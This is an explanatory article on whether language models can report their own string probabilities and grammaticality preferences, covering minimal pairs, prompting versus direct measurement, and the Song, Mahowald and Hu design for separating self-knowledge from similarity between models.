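# Whether language models have privileged access to their own grammaticality judgments and next-word predictions

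## What would it mean for a language model to know its own judgments about language?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Users can ask chatbots, which run on large language models, about the models themselves. A model would have privileged access if it could report its own internal states in a way that no outside observer could match. Language is a convenient place to look for this because a researcher can ask a model which of two sentences is grammatical, then check whether the answer draws on the probabilities the model assigns to them. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, ran this check on 21 open-source models and found no evidence of privileged access. Some tests outside language have given positive results, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field,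 describes the overall evidence as mixed.

### Tokens and string probability

A model processes text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and Meta's much larger Llama 3 has one of 128,256. Given the beginning of a text, the model computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. After "The keys to the cabinet", a good model of English gives a sizeable probability to "are", a smaller one to "is" and a tiny one to "giraffe". To generate text, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the computation again.

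The same numbers yield a probability for a whole sentence, its string probability. By the chain rule of probability theory, the probability of a sequence of tokens w₁ to wₙ is the probability of the first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end:

P(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁ w₂) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

A product of many numbers below one is tiny, so researchers usually take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) computes the log probability of each token given everything to its left and adds up the results. The total is negative, and a total closer to zero means a more likely sentence. This is direct measurement, because the experimenter feeds in the sentence and reads off the numbers without asking the model anything.

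A string's probability alone is weak evidence of whether it is grammatical. Long sentences tend to have lower probabilities than short ones, and rare words lower the probability of a well-formed sentence. Even a garbled string has a nonzero probability, because a model gives every token at least some probability.

### Minimal pairs

Researchers get round this by comparing two sentences that are almost the same:

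- The keys to the cabinet are on the desk.
- The keys to the cabinet is on the desk.

These sentences form a minimal pair because they differ only in the feature that makes one grammatical and the other not. The first five words are identical, so they contribute the same factor to both string probabilities. Suppose a model gives "are" a probability of 0.2 after these words and "is" a probability of 0.01, and that "on the desk" is equally likely after either verb. The first sentence is then twenty times as probable as the second, even if people rarely write about cabinet keys.

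The word "cabinet" makes the test harder because it stands between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number. Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, call such a noun an attractor. A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would favour "is". To favour "are", it has to connect the verb with "keys", which takes some sensitivity to the structure of the sentence. A single pair can still mislead, because a model that favoured plural verbs in any sentence with several nouns would also pass. Marvin and Linzen therefore included every combination of singular and plural nouns. Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020), in *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*, counted an item as a success only when the model favoured the right verb for both a singular and a plural subject. In the running example,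 the model would also have to favour "The key to the cabinets is on the desk" over the same sentence with "are".

The step from "more probable" to "grammatical" still needs an argument, because the two notions differ. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes grammatical sentences, which conform to the rules of the language, from likely ones, which tend to occur in natural text. Noam Chomsky's 1957 example, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", was very improbable when he coined it, yet English speakers recognise it as grammatical.

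Hu, Wilcox and colleagues supply the missing argument with a simple model of how text comes about. A writer has a message m to convey and either puts it into words according to the rules (g = 1) or makes an error (g = 0). The probability of a string s is then a sum over all the messages and both outcomes:

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

They assume that each message has exactly one grammatical wording, that errors occur with some small probability ε, and that a single error turns the wording into one of K nearby ungrammatical strings. If both sentences in a pair share the message m, and we ignore the small contribution of other messages, the grammatical sentence has a probability of about (1 − ε) × P(m), and its neighbour, one error away, has about (1 − ε) × (ε/K) × P(m). Dividing the first by the second cancels P(m) and leaves K/ε, so the ratio doesn't depend on the topic. The grammatical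 sentence should therefore be much more probable than its neighbour, both in real text and in any model that has learned the statistics of that text well.

This reasoning holds only if the messages match. The ungrammatical "He went to the store herself" may well be more probable than "Cordelia went to the store herself", since people write "he" far more often than "Cordelia". GPT-2 assigns a higher probability to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" than to "The moons emerge", probably because people seldom write about several moons. Researchers who build minimal pairs try to keep such differences small, but they can rarely eliminate them.

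Evelina Leivada and colleagues objected to this method in 2024 because people can reject an ungrammatical sentence without seeing a better one beside it. They argued that if probability reflected grammar, some threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues looked for such a threshold in five English datasets and found none. On a scale where 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation, no score they tried got above 0.75. Yet the same models assigned higher probability to the grammatical sentence in about 80% of minimal pairs. The framework predicts both results, because unpaired sentences carry different messages, and those differences affect probability much more than grammar does. The objection does show that string probability can't serve as a general test of grammaticality, but a study of self-knowledge needs only a preference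 between two given sentences, because a researcher can also ask the model about that preference.

### Acceptability judgments in linguistics

Linguists face a similar problem with people. Most English speakers will reject "The keys to the cabinet is on the desk", but many of them could not state the rule it breaks, because their knowledge of it is implicit. To study this knowledge, linguists ask native speakers how acceptable sentences sound. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues use data in which speakers rated each sentence on a seven-point scale. They found that sentence pairs with larger gaps in human ratings tended to have larger gaps in the models' log probabilities.

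A sentence is grammatical if it follows the rules of a language, whereas its acceptability is how good it seems to a speaker. A broken rule can make a sentence less acceptable, but so can an odd meaning. A hurried reader may also accept an ungrammatical sentence, such as "The keys to the cabinet is on the desk", because the singular "cabinet" stands right before the verb. Linguists therefore treat acceptability judgments as evidence from which they infer the rules, and they often use minimal pairs to hold other influences constant.

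Researchers now ask language models the same kind of question. Song, Mahowald and Hu, for instance, give a model both sentences about the keys, numbered 1 and 2, and ask which is the better English sentence. A question like this, about a piece of language, is called a metalinguistic prompt. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026) compares three methods on the same material: string probabilities, a forced choice between two sentences, and a yes-or-no question about one sentence at a time.

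Prompts such as "Is this sentence grammatical?" are easy to write and make models seem directly comparable with human participants, but answering them takes more than knowledge of grammar. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues imagine a model whose training text never contained the word "grammatical". It would have learned the same sentence structures as any other model but still could not answer the question. A model may therefore answer wrongly because it has trouble with the question, and even a correct answer doesn't show what the model based it on.

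### Privileged access

In philosophy, a person has privileged access to a mental state if she is better placed than anyone else to know about it. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, illustrate the idea with hunger. You know that you are hungry without watching your own behaviour, while other people have to go by your face, your words or a physiological measurement. (Strictly, hunger is partly a state of the body, and Sackur (2026), in *Introspection*, keeps knowledge of bodily states apart from introspection proper. The asymmetry between you and everyone else is what matters here.)

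People don't learn everything about themselves this way. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) points out, you might notice that you keep driving across town for Thai food and conclude that you like it. A friend who noticed the same trips could draw the same conclusion.

Human self-reports can also rest on outside evidence even when they seem to come from within. The classic review, *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), covers experiments in which people explained their own choices and judgments. In one, shoppers chose stockings from a display. Position influenced their choice, but they did not mention it and denied it when someone suggested it. In another, hearing that a job applicant had spilled coffee during the interview affected participants' ratings of the applicant's flexibility more than they realised. People's explanations closely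 resembled the guesses of outside observers. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their behaviour using everyday theories of cause and effect. On their account, even a correct report comes from a theory that happens to fit, not from introspection.

Nisbett and Wilson's claim was about the causes of behaviour. They accepted that people know their current sensations and attitudes with near certainty. Other researchers still dispute how to interpret the experiments. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel went further in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008), arguing that people make gross mistakes even about their own current experience. Human introspection is therefore a poor standard for machines, but researchers can still use Nisbett and Wilson's method of comparing a self-report with the guess of an outsider who has no inside information.

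### Why language makes a convenient test

To check a self-report, a researcher needs an independent way to find out what the reported state was. This is rarely possible with people. If someone says she was just thinking about dogs, no instrument can confirm it in any detail. A chatbot's description of its goals is also hard to check, because researchers have no agreed way to measure a model's goals, or even to establish that it has any.

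By contrast, anyone with the model's files can compute the exact probability the model assigns to each of the two sentences about the keys, and can repeat the measurement as often as necessary. Song, Mahowald and Hu chose grammar and word prediction because in both they could compare the model's answer with a known quantity. The comparison is more direct for word prediction, since the probability of the next word is what the model computes. For grammar, it also relies on the argument for minimal pairs.

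The measurement requires access to the model's probabilities, which the companies behind most commercial models do not provide, so the research relies on models whose files are public. The probabilities are also only one kind of internal state, so a model that fails to report them could still have some access to other internal states.

### Correctness, agreement and access

A researcher who asks a model about a minimal pair can examine the answer in three ways, and much confusion comes from mixing them up.

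| Question about the answer | What the researcher compares it with |
|---|---|
| Is it correct? | The rules of the language, or the judgments of native speakers |
| Does it agree with the model's own probabilities? | The sentence that has the higher string probability in that model |
| Does it agree because the model consulted those probabilities? | What the answer would have been without any such consultation |

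A model's answer to a question about grammar can be wrong about English and still match the model's own probabilities. GPT-2, for example, assigns a higher probability to "The moon emerge" than to "The moons emerge". If a user asked a model with these probabilities which sentence is better English, "The moons emerge" would be the correct answer, but "The moon emerge" would match the model's probabilities. In cases like this, a test that scores only correctness would penalize a model for giving the answer that matches its own probabilities.

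Agreement and access are harder to tell apart. On the sentences about the keys, most good models will favour "are" under both methods. A model's answer may depend on its probabilities, so that a model with different probabilities would have answered differently. Or the model may have learned from thousands of grammar lessons in its training text that a plural subject takes a plural verb, and may answer from that rule. Its probabilities would also favour "are", because most published English follows the rule, so the answer and the probabilities would agree even though neither depended on the other. Pasternak stresses that judgments of the second kind could still be accurate, and that linguists could still use them to find out something about what a model has learned.

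A system's report may depend on the state it describes without the system having privileged access to that state. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) describes an experimenter who takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. The man correctly reports that he has a fever, and his report depends on the state of his body through the thermometer reading, but anyone else in the room could have read the same thermometer. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comşa and Shanahan, 2025) proposes a looser definition, under which an accurate report with a causal link to the state is enough for introspection. Song, Lederman and colleagues also require the system's own method to be more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

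For the sentences about the keys, the natural outsider is a second language model. It has no access to the first model's probabilities, but it learned from similar English text and will also usually favour "are". Its answers may therefore match the first model's probabilities almost as well as the first model's own answers do. Only if the first model's answers matched those probabilities better than the second model's did would there be a sign of privileged access.

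## Do a model's answers about language match the probabilities it assigns?

By 2023, linguists were asking language models questions about grammar and using the answers to infer what the models had learned. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, tested whether that inference is sound. They evaluated six models on the same material using metalinguistic prompts, which ask about language, and direct measurements of the models' probabilities. The two methods often gave different results. The models are long out of date, but later research on self-access builds on this comparison.

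In one of their examples, a researcher can measure the probabilities of "is" and "are" directly after "The keys to the cabinet", or after a question that contains those words and asks which word is most likely to come next. A model that reported its predictions perfectly would give the same probabilities both times. But the probabilities may differ, because the question is now part of the text that the model is continuing.

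### One item, four methods

Hu and Levy used three sizes of Flan-T5, a Google model trained to follow instructions, and three models from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. The Flan-T5 models have 80 million, 780 million and 3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Of the OpenAI models, text-curie-001 is essentially a plain text predictor. OpenAI further trained text-davinci-002 on chosen examples, and text-davinci-003 on human feedback as well.

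Each item went through direct measurement and three kinds of prompt. Here is how this worked for a sentence about butterflies whose last word is "wings":

| Method | What the model receives before the researchers read off the probability of "wings" |
|---|---|
| Direct measurement | "A butterfly is a flying insect with four large" |
| Simple question | "What word is most likely to come next in the following sentence?", then the unfinished sentence |
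| Instruction | A line that casts the model as a writing assistant and tells it to name the likeliest next word, then the unfinished sentence |
| Complex question | The unfinished sentence, then "What is the best next word? Answer:" |

In the simple question and the instruction, the unfinished sentence comes last, so a model can do well by ignoring the request and continuing the sentence. The complex question makes this harder because other words come between the sentence and the answer.

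Hu and Levy gave the models four tasks. For word prediction, the task in the table, they used 384 simple factual sentences and 222 items from March 2023 news articles, which the models were very unlikely to have seen in training. Word comparison offered a plausible and an implausible ending, as in "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview" (395 pairs). The other two tasks tested grammar and shared 735 minimal pairs from two standard collections, SyntaxGym and BLiMP (the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs). In sentence judgment, the prompt contained one sentence, such as "Every child has studied", and asked whether it was good English, yes or no. In sentence comparison, the prompt contained both sentences of a pair, numbered 1 and 2, and asked which was better.

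The researchers compared the probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers, such as "1" and "2", instead of having it write a reply. This gives two numbers for each minimal pair. ΔDirect is the log probability of the grammatical sentence minus that of the ungrammatical one. In the earlier example, with probabilities of 0.2 for "are" and 0.01 for "is", ΔDirect is ln(0.2/0.01), or about 3.0.

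ΔMeta is the corresponding difference in log probability between the two answers to the prompt. A model may lean towards "1" whatever the number stands for, so Hu and Levy ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the results. For example, if the grammatical sentence comes first and the model gives "1" a probability of 0.6 and "2" a probability of 0.3, the difference is ln 2, or 0.69. If the order is reversed and the model gives "2" a probability of 0.5 and "1" a probability of 0.4, the difference is ln 1.25, or 0.22. ΔMeta is the mean of the two, about 0.46. Sentence judgment has no numbered options, so for that task they compared the log probability of "Yes" after the grammatical sentence with its log probability after the ungrammatical one.

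Flan-T5 first learned by filling gaps in text, so Hu and Levy had to adapt their direct measurement. They hid each word of a sentence in turn and added up the log probabilities that the model gave to the hidden words. They used this total in place of the string probability that the chain rule would give.

### How closely the answers matched

Measuring probabilities directly nearly always gave the best results. Exceptions included the smallest Flan-T5, which predicted final words best after an instruction, and the two davinci models, which did relatively well on word comparison with the complex question. On grammar, every model that performed above chance answered more accurately when the prompt showed both sentences of a pair than when it showed only one. Some of the errors in yes-or-no tests therefore come from the format rather than a lack of knowledge.

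A small trial in Mandarin Chinese with text-davinci-003 produced the opposite result. On sentence comparison, direct measurement was right for about 60% of pairs and prompting for about 80%. Hu and Levy suggest that the model, which OpenAI had optimized for English, performed poorly on an isolated Chinese sentence and benefited from the additional Chinese in the prompt. If so, direct measurement can also understate what a model has learned.

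To find out how well the two methods agreed, they computed Pearson's correlation coefficient r across items. It is 1 when two sets of numbers rise together in a perfectly straight line, 0 when they have no linear relation, and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. For word prediction they correlated the log probabilities of the actual last word, and for the other tasks the differences just described. These are the averages over the six models:

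| Task | Simple question | Instruction | Complex question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word prediction | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Word comparison | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Sentence judgment | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Sentence comparison | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

Hu and Levy conclude that a model's answers match its probabilities less closely the more the task differs from next-word prediction and the more the prompt differs from a direct measurement of those probabilities.

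The results for individual models complicate this. For text-curie-001, the correlation on word prediction was 0.95 with the simple question but only 0.43 with the complex one. The first correlation was probably high because the model simply continued the sentence, as it would have done without any question.

On sentence comparison, none of the six models was close to the average correlation of 0.23 for the simple question. Four had correlations between 0.41 and 0.45, text-curie-001 was at zero, and the smallest Flan-T5 was at −0.32, so its answers tended to run against its probabilities. For three of the top four, answers matched probabilities about as well as on word comparison, so much of the steep fall in the table comes from text-curie-001 and the smallest Flan-T5.

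Even so, a correlation of 0.45 means ΔDirect accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in ΔMeta (0.45² ≈ 0.20). The two methods could still have picked the same sentence in most pairs. Even if a model favoured the grammatical sentence under both methods in every pair, the correlation could be low if the pairs with a large ΔDirect were not the ones with a large ΔMeta.

### Competence and performance

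Linguists since Chomsky have distinguished competence, a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language, from performance, her use of it on a particular occasion. A tired speaker may stumble over a sentence she can understand. Hu and Levy propose that, if the distinction applies to models, competence corresponds to the information in a model's string probabilities and performance to its behaviour when prompted. A model could then answer wrongly even though its probabilities contain the right information.

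The linguist Roni Katzir had argued earlier in 2023 that models have no such distinction between competence and performance. People often misread sentences with several nested clauses, but many recover if they get more time, which suggests that they had the knowledge but ran short of memory or attention. On Katzir's account, more time doesn't help a model, because its behaviour directly reflects its competence. He reported that when he told ChatGPT to think longer about one such sentence, it repeated that the sentence made no sense.

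Hu and Levy note that models can correct their errors when the prompt includes worked examples or the models write out their reasoning before answering. This fits Hu and Levy's proposal better than it fits the claim that extra resources are useless.

Still, Katzir's view raises a difficulty, because a prompted answer also consists of next-token probabilities, such as those of "1" and "2" after a question. Both methods therefore use the same kind of number from the same model, and calling one of them competence means judging that it depends less on skills other than grammar. That judgment is usually fair for direct measurement in English, but the Chinese trial suggests that it does not hold everywhere.

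### The dispute over 80 sentences

Researchers publicly disputed the choice of method in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT whether each of 80 English sentences was grammatically correct. Half the sentences were ungrammatical, and the set covered eight phenomena, such as agreement and adverb order. They asked each model about every sentence ten times, which gave 2,400 answers. Eighty native speakers judged the same sentences, ten people for each phenomenon, also with ten repetitions.

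The models answered correctly 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They said yes 75% of the time. Text-davinci-003 said yes 89% of the time, accepting nearly all the grammatical sentences and most of the ungrammatical ones. The models had an estimated 18% to 26% chance of changing their answer from one repetition to the next. People and models did not differ significantly on the grammatical sentences, but people did far better on the ungrammatical ones and became more consistent as they went along. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models had not learned the relevant rules.

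They anticipated the objection that the models might not have understood the question. They wrote that if this means models do not understand the question as people do, the objection supports their case. They added that if critics can reject any test that works for people as unsuitable for models, no evidence could count against the claim that models have human-like language abilities.

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, re-tested the models by directly comparing the probabilities they assigned to paired sentences that differed only in the grammatical feature at issue. The models gave the higher probability to the grammatical sentence in all or nearly all pairs for every phenomenon except centre embedding, in which one clause sits inside another. For example, if "lost" is removed from "The key that the guard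 who the thief bribed lost was old", the sentence is missing a verb, yet many readers do not notice. The human participants judged such sentences correctly only 47.1% of the time.

The probabilities also tracked the human judgments. The less surprising a sentence was relative to its partner, the more people had accepted it, with correlations of −0.74 for text-davinci-002 and −0.67 for text-davinci-003. (These are negative because the measure is surprisal, the log probability with its sign reversed, which is higher for less likely sentences.)

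Hu, Mahowald and colleagues also repeated the prompting with the full instructions that people had seen, which asked for C if the sentence was correct and N if it was not. Of the four models they tested this way, only text-davinci-002 still had a yes-bias. Both davinci models remained near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 outscored the human participants under Dentella and colleagues' original marking. Hu, Mahowald and colleagues also questioned that marking, because 43% of participants had accepted adverb sentences such as "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which it counted as ungrammatical.

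Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) objected in *Reply to Hu et al* that the re-test held people and models to different standards. People had judged single sentences, whereas the models only had to rank two, and no people had done the ranking task. Fewer than half of the sentences in the re-test came from the original study. Leivada and colleagues also disputed how Hu, Mahowald and colleagues had scored the prompted answers. One answer scored as correct was "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", which doesn't look like a judgment about a sentence.

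Their main argument was the objection about the missing threshold. Even the best cut-off they could find on the probability of single sentences did little better than guessing. For the two models that all three papers tested, the results look like this:

| Test | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no question about one sentence (Dentella and colleagues) | 59% correct | 56% correct |
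| Higher probability within a pair (Hu and colleagues) | At or near 100%, except for centre embedding | At or near 100%, except for centre embedding |
| Best cut-off on the probability of one sentence (Leivada and colleagues) | 60% correct | 58% correct |

*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), a review of the field, supports the re-test and says the original negative results "should be strongly qualified". This seems right about what the models had learned, since their success on nearly every pair is hard to explain if they had learned nothing about the rules. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues later explained why a single cut-off fails.

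The reply matters more for how well answers and probabilities match. When both methods are used on single sentences, their scores are almost the same. The large gap appears when the researcher measures probabilities for pairs of sentences but asks the model about single sentences. Even equal scores don't show that answers and probabilities agree, because the two methods could be right about different sentences. None of the three papers compares them sentence by sentence.

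### Task demands

Developmental psychologists know that a child may fail a test of an ability she has because she misunderstands the question, can't hold all the information in mind or can't suppress a tempting response. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, applied this idea to models. Auxiliary task demands are the challenges a test poses beyond the ability it is meant to measure. To answer a question about the keys, a model that knows agreement must still interpret the question, relate it to the sentences and produce the right label.

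Hu and Frank predicted that such demands would hurt weaker models more, as they do younger children. They tested 13 open base models from five families, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. For word prediction, they used LAMBADA, a set of short passages whose last word depends on the whole text. For grammar, they used 650 minimal pairs from BLiMP and the pairs from the dispute over the 80 sentences. In the grammar prompt, they asked which of two sentences was more grammatically correct, and they counted the answers for both orders.

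The gap on grammar is the difference in log odds between direct measurement and prompting. If a method gets a proportion p of the pairs right, its log odds are ln(p/(1 − p)). Suppose a small model gets 80% of pairs right under direct measurement but only 50% when prompted. Its gap is ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.5/0.5), or 1.39. If a larger model scores 85% and 80%, its gap is 0.35. For word prediction, the gap is the difference between the log probabilities of the correct last word under the two methods.

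In both tasks, direct measurement generally gave better results than prompting, and the gap tended to shrink as models got larger. The statistical evidence is much stronger for word prediction (p = 0.005) than for grammar (p = 0.046, just under the usual threshold of 0.05). On grammar, the gap stayed fairly flat in two of the model families, Pythia and OLMo, whose prompted answers were not clearly better than chance at any size tested. Hu and Frank suggest that the gap might narrow only in larger models of these families.

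They also followed one model, OLMo 7B, through ten stages of its training. On word prediction, scores from direct measurement reached a high level early and then levelled off, while scores from prompting kept improving. A researcher who relied on prompts would conclude that the ability appeared later than it did. The comparison could not be repeated for grammar because even the fully trained model answered the grammar prompts poorly.

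These were base models, not trained to follow instructions, and each task had only one prompt, so the size of the gap may be different in chatbots. The direction does seem to hold more widely, since Song, Mahowald and Hu also found in 2025 that larger models do better when prompted. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* lists the masking effect among the difficulties of comparing people with machines.

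### Agreement without an outsider

Hu and Levy describe prompting as a test of whether a model can access and report the information in its own probabilities. This assumes that a matching answer comes from access, but their experiments could not check that because they compared each model's answers only with its own probabilities. On sentence comparison, text-davinci-003's answers had a correlation of about 0.4 with its own probabilities, but they might have correlated just as strongly with text-davinci-002's, since both models learned from large amounts of English.

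The mismatches are just as hard to interpret. A model with some access to its own probabilities could still give answers that don't match them because it handles the question badly. When the gap narrows in larger models, they may have better access, or they may have learned more about grammar and answering questions. Neither Hu and Levy nor Hu and Frank can separate these explanations, because neither study compared one model's answers with another model's probabilities.

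## How can privileged access be told apart from similarity between models?

Song, Mahowald and Hu compared each model's answers about grammar with its own probabilities and with those of other models, which earlier studies had not done. If a model has privileged access, its answers should match its own probabilities best. But this could also happen without privileged access, because a model resembles itself more closely than any other model does. Most of their design deals with this problem.

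### Why similarity can look like self-knowledge

A language model learns to imitate the statistics of its training text. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) point out in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* that models that fitted those statistics perfectly would all assign the same probabilities. Real models don't fit them perfectly, but they learn from similar collections of English, so they agree about many sentences. Their disagreements may come from differences in their training text.

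Suppose model A is trained on British text and model B on American text. British newspapers often write "The team are winning", where American ones write "The team is winning", so model A will give "The team are winning" a higher probability than model B does. Model A is also more likely to say yes if a user asks whether the sentence is good English, because its training text included British grammar books that allow such sentences. Its answers will therefore match its own probabilities better than they match model B's, even if it doesn't use those probabilities to answer.

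Suppose model C learned from the same British text as model A. C's probabilities should match A's answers about as well as A's own probabilities do. A researcher who compared A only with B would see apparent evidence of privileged access, which would disappear in a comparison with C.

A model's advantage over an outsider in predicting its own behavior is therefore stronger evidence of privileged access when the outsider is more similar to it. Song, Mahowald and Hu define introspection as the degree to which a model's answers predict its own probabilities beyond what a model with nearly identical knowledge would predict. They call this extra match a same-model effect.

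Researchers outside linguistics often use a different control. As *Would this change your answer?* (2026) explains, they train two models on identical data about how one of them behaves, then test whether that model is the better predictor of its own behaviour. The two models may still differ in what they learned before this training. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) restates the resulting objection that models may simply be better at predicting models that resemble them, since every model resembles itself most.

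The objection applies only to positive results, since similarity gives a model an advantage in predicting itself. Song, Lederman and colleagues tested models' reports about temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token. They had four commercial models write sentences at low and high temperatures and report which setting was in use. Other models then guessed the setting from the same prompt and sentence. The models' reports about their own sentences were no more accurate than the other models' guesses, and neither beat chance, so the researchers didn't need to correct for similarity.

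### From two sentences to two numbers

Song, Mahowald and Hu tested grammar with 1,048 minimal pairs. They took 670 from BLiMP, ten for each of its sentence patterns, and 378 from earlier studies that collected example sentences from the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*. They kept only the journal pairs whose sentences differ by a single word.

Each pair gives two numbers for each model, much as in Hu and Levy's experiments. If S₁ is the grammatical sentence and S₂ the ungrammatical one, direct measurement gives:

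ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

To get the other number, the researchers put the question twice. Prompt p₁ lists the grammatical sentence as option 1, and prompt p₂ lists it as option 2. They then compute:

ΔMeta = ½ × [(log P("1" | p₁) − log P("2" | p₁)) + (log P("2" | p₂) − log P("1" | p₂))]

Each inner bracket is the model's preference for the number that stands for the grammatical sentence. In both formulas, a positive result means the model favours the grammatical sentence, and a larger result means a stronger preference.

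In an example with invented numbers, a model assigns the sentence about the keys to the cabinet a log probability of −30.2 with "are" and −34.1 with "is". ΔDirect is −30.2 − (−34.1) = 3.9, so the grammatical sentence is about 49 times as probable (e^3.9 ≈ 49). When the researchers ask which is the better English sentence, the difference between the two answers is 0.6 in the first order and 0.4 in the second. ΔMeta is the average of these two differences, 0.5.

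Averaging the two orders cancels any bias towards one of the numbers. If s is the model's preference for the grammatical sentence and b is its preference for the answer "1", the first order gives s + b and the second gives s − b, so the average is s. In the example, s is 0.5 and b is 0.1.

The researchers used eight prompts. Five show both sentences and ask the model to choose one, and the other three show one sentence at a time and ask for a verdict. For the single-sentence prompts, ΔMeta is the model's preference for the favourable verdict on the grammatical sentence minus the same preference on the ungrammatical one. This subtraction cancels any bias towards "yes" that is equally strong for every sentence.

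Some of the prompts ask which sentence is grammatical, acceptable or better English. Three others ask about the model's own behaviour, for example "Which sentence are you, as a large language model, more likely to produce?" These ask more directly about string probability.

Every prompt ends with the words "My answer is" because a chatbot might otherwise begin its reply with something besides the number, which would make the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the next token a poor guide to its answer.

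The same method works for word prediction, with two candidate next words, w₁ and w₂, after the same beginning C in place of the two sentences. ΔDirect is then log P(w₁ | C) − log P(w₂ | C).

### Matching one model's answers with another model's probabilities

Like Hu and Levy, the researchers used Pearson's r across items to measure how well answers and probabilities match. ΔDirect and ΔMeta are on different scales (3.9 and 0.5 in the example), since ΔDirect compares whole sentences and ΔMeta compares the answers "1" and "2". Multiplying all the values of either measure by the same positive number leaves r unchanged, so the difference in scale does not matter.

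They could also take the two sets of numbers from different models. Here are four minimal pairs, again with invented values:

| Minimal pair | ΔMeta of model A | ΔDirect of model A | ΔDirect of model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet | 0.5 | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| Another pair | 0.9 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Another pair | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Another pair | 0.1 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

Model A's answers correlate at 0.66 with its own probabilities and at 0.38 with model B's. Some drop is expected even without privileged access, because the two models' probabilities are not identical (they correlate at 0.93). To judge whether this drop is too large for similarity to explain, a researcher has to compare many models and measure how quickly the correlation usually declines as models become less alike.

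Song, Mahowald and Hu tested 21 open models, with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, from four families: Meta's Llama 3, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2, and Mistral. They correlated each model's answers with the probabilities from every model, including itself, and averaged the results over the prompts. This gave 441 combinations (21 × 21), 21 of which compared a model's answers with its own probabilities. Each pair of different models was counted in both directions, because Llama's answers may match Qwen's probabilities better than Qwen's answers match Llama's probabilities.

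Many of the minimal pairs are so easy that nearly all the models favour the same sentence under both methods. Such pairs leave little room for a model to predict itself better than it predicts others. The researchers therefore limited the main analysis to the pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed, which left 294 of the 1,048. They repeated the analysis on the full set.

The same difficulty arises in research on whether models know when their answers are right. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether a model's answer was correct, using either that model's internal activations or another model's. On a standard evaluation, the model's own activations gave no advantage. The researchers suspected this was because different models tend to get the same questions right, which could hide any private knowledge.

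### Measuring similarity

Song, Mahowald and Hu measured similarity in two ways. The simpler one sorts every combination of models into one of five categories according to what they have in common. From most to least similar, these are:

| Category | Relation between the models | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Self | The same model | Llama 3.1 8B with itself |
| Seed variant | The same model, trained with a different random seed | Two versions of OLMo 2 7B |
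| Base/instruct | A base model and its instruct version | Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct |
| Same family | Models from one family with none of the closer relations above | OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 2 13B |
| Other | Models with none of these relations | Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B |

Seed variants are the study's closest match to model C in the British example. A random seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of training. Only the OLMo family had such variants, three for each of its two sizes, trained on the same data in different orders. For each size, the researchers also included the final OLMo model, whose parameters are averages.

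Seed variants can still differ. Fehlauer and colleagues followed small models of up to 410 million parameters through training, comparing versions that differed only in their seed. The versions became more alike as they learned how common each word is, then drew apart as they began to use context. Later they slowly became more alike again, faster in larger models, while the smallest ended training about as far apart as they had started. The pattern was broadly the same on BLiMP's minimal pairs. By the end, the versions agreed more on function words, such as "the" and "she", than on nouns, verbs and adjectives.

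The OLMo models are at least 17 times as large as the largest of these, so their seed variants should be closer if the trend continues. Song, Mahowald and Hu could check this with their other measure of similarity, the correlation between the two models' ΔDirect values (0.93 in the table of invented values). This correlation is always 1 for a model and itself, and for seed variants it was not significantly lower than 1 (p = 0.27). It was significantly lower for the other three categories.

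This second measure requires no knowledge of how the models were built. It also picks up differences within a category. Two large models from different companies may well agree more than a large and a small model from the same company, even though the categories rank the same-company pair as more similar. Because the measure uses only the probabilities of the sentences, a model's trouble with the prompts can't affect it.

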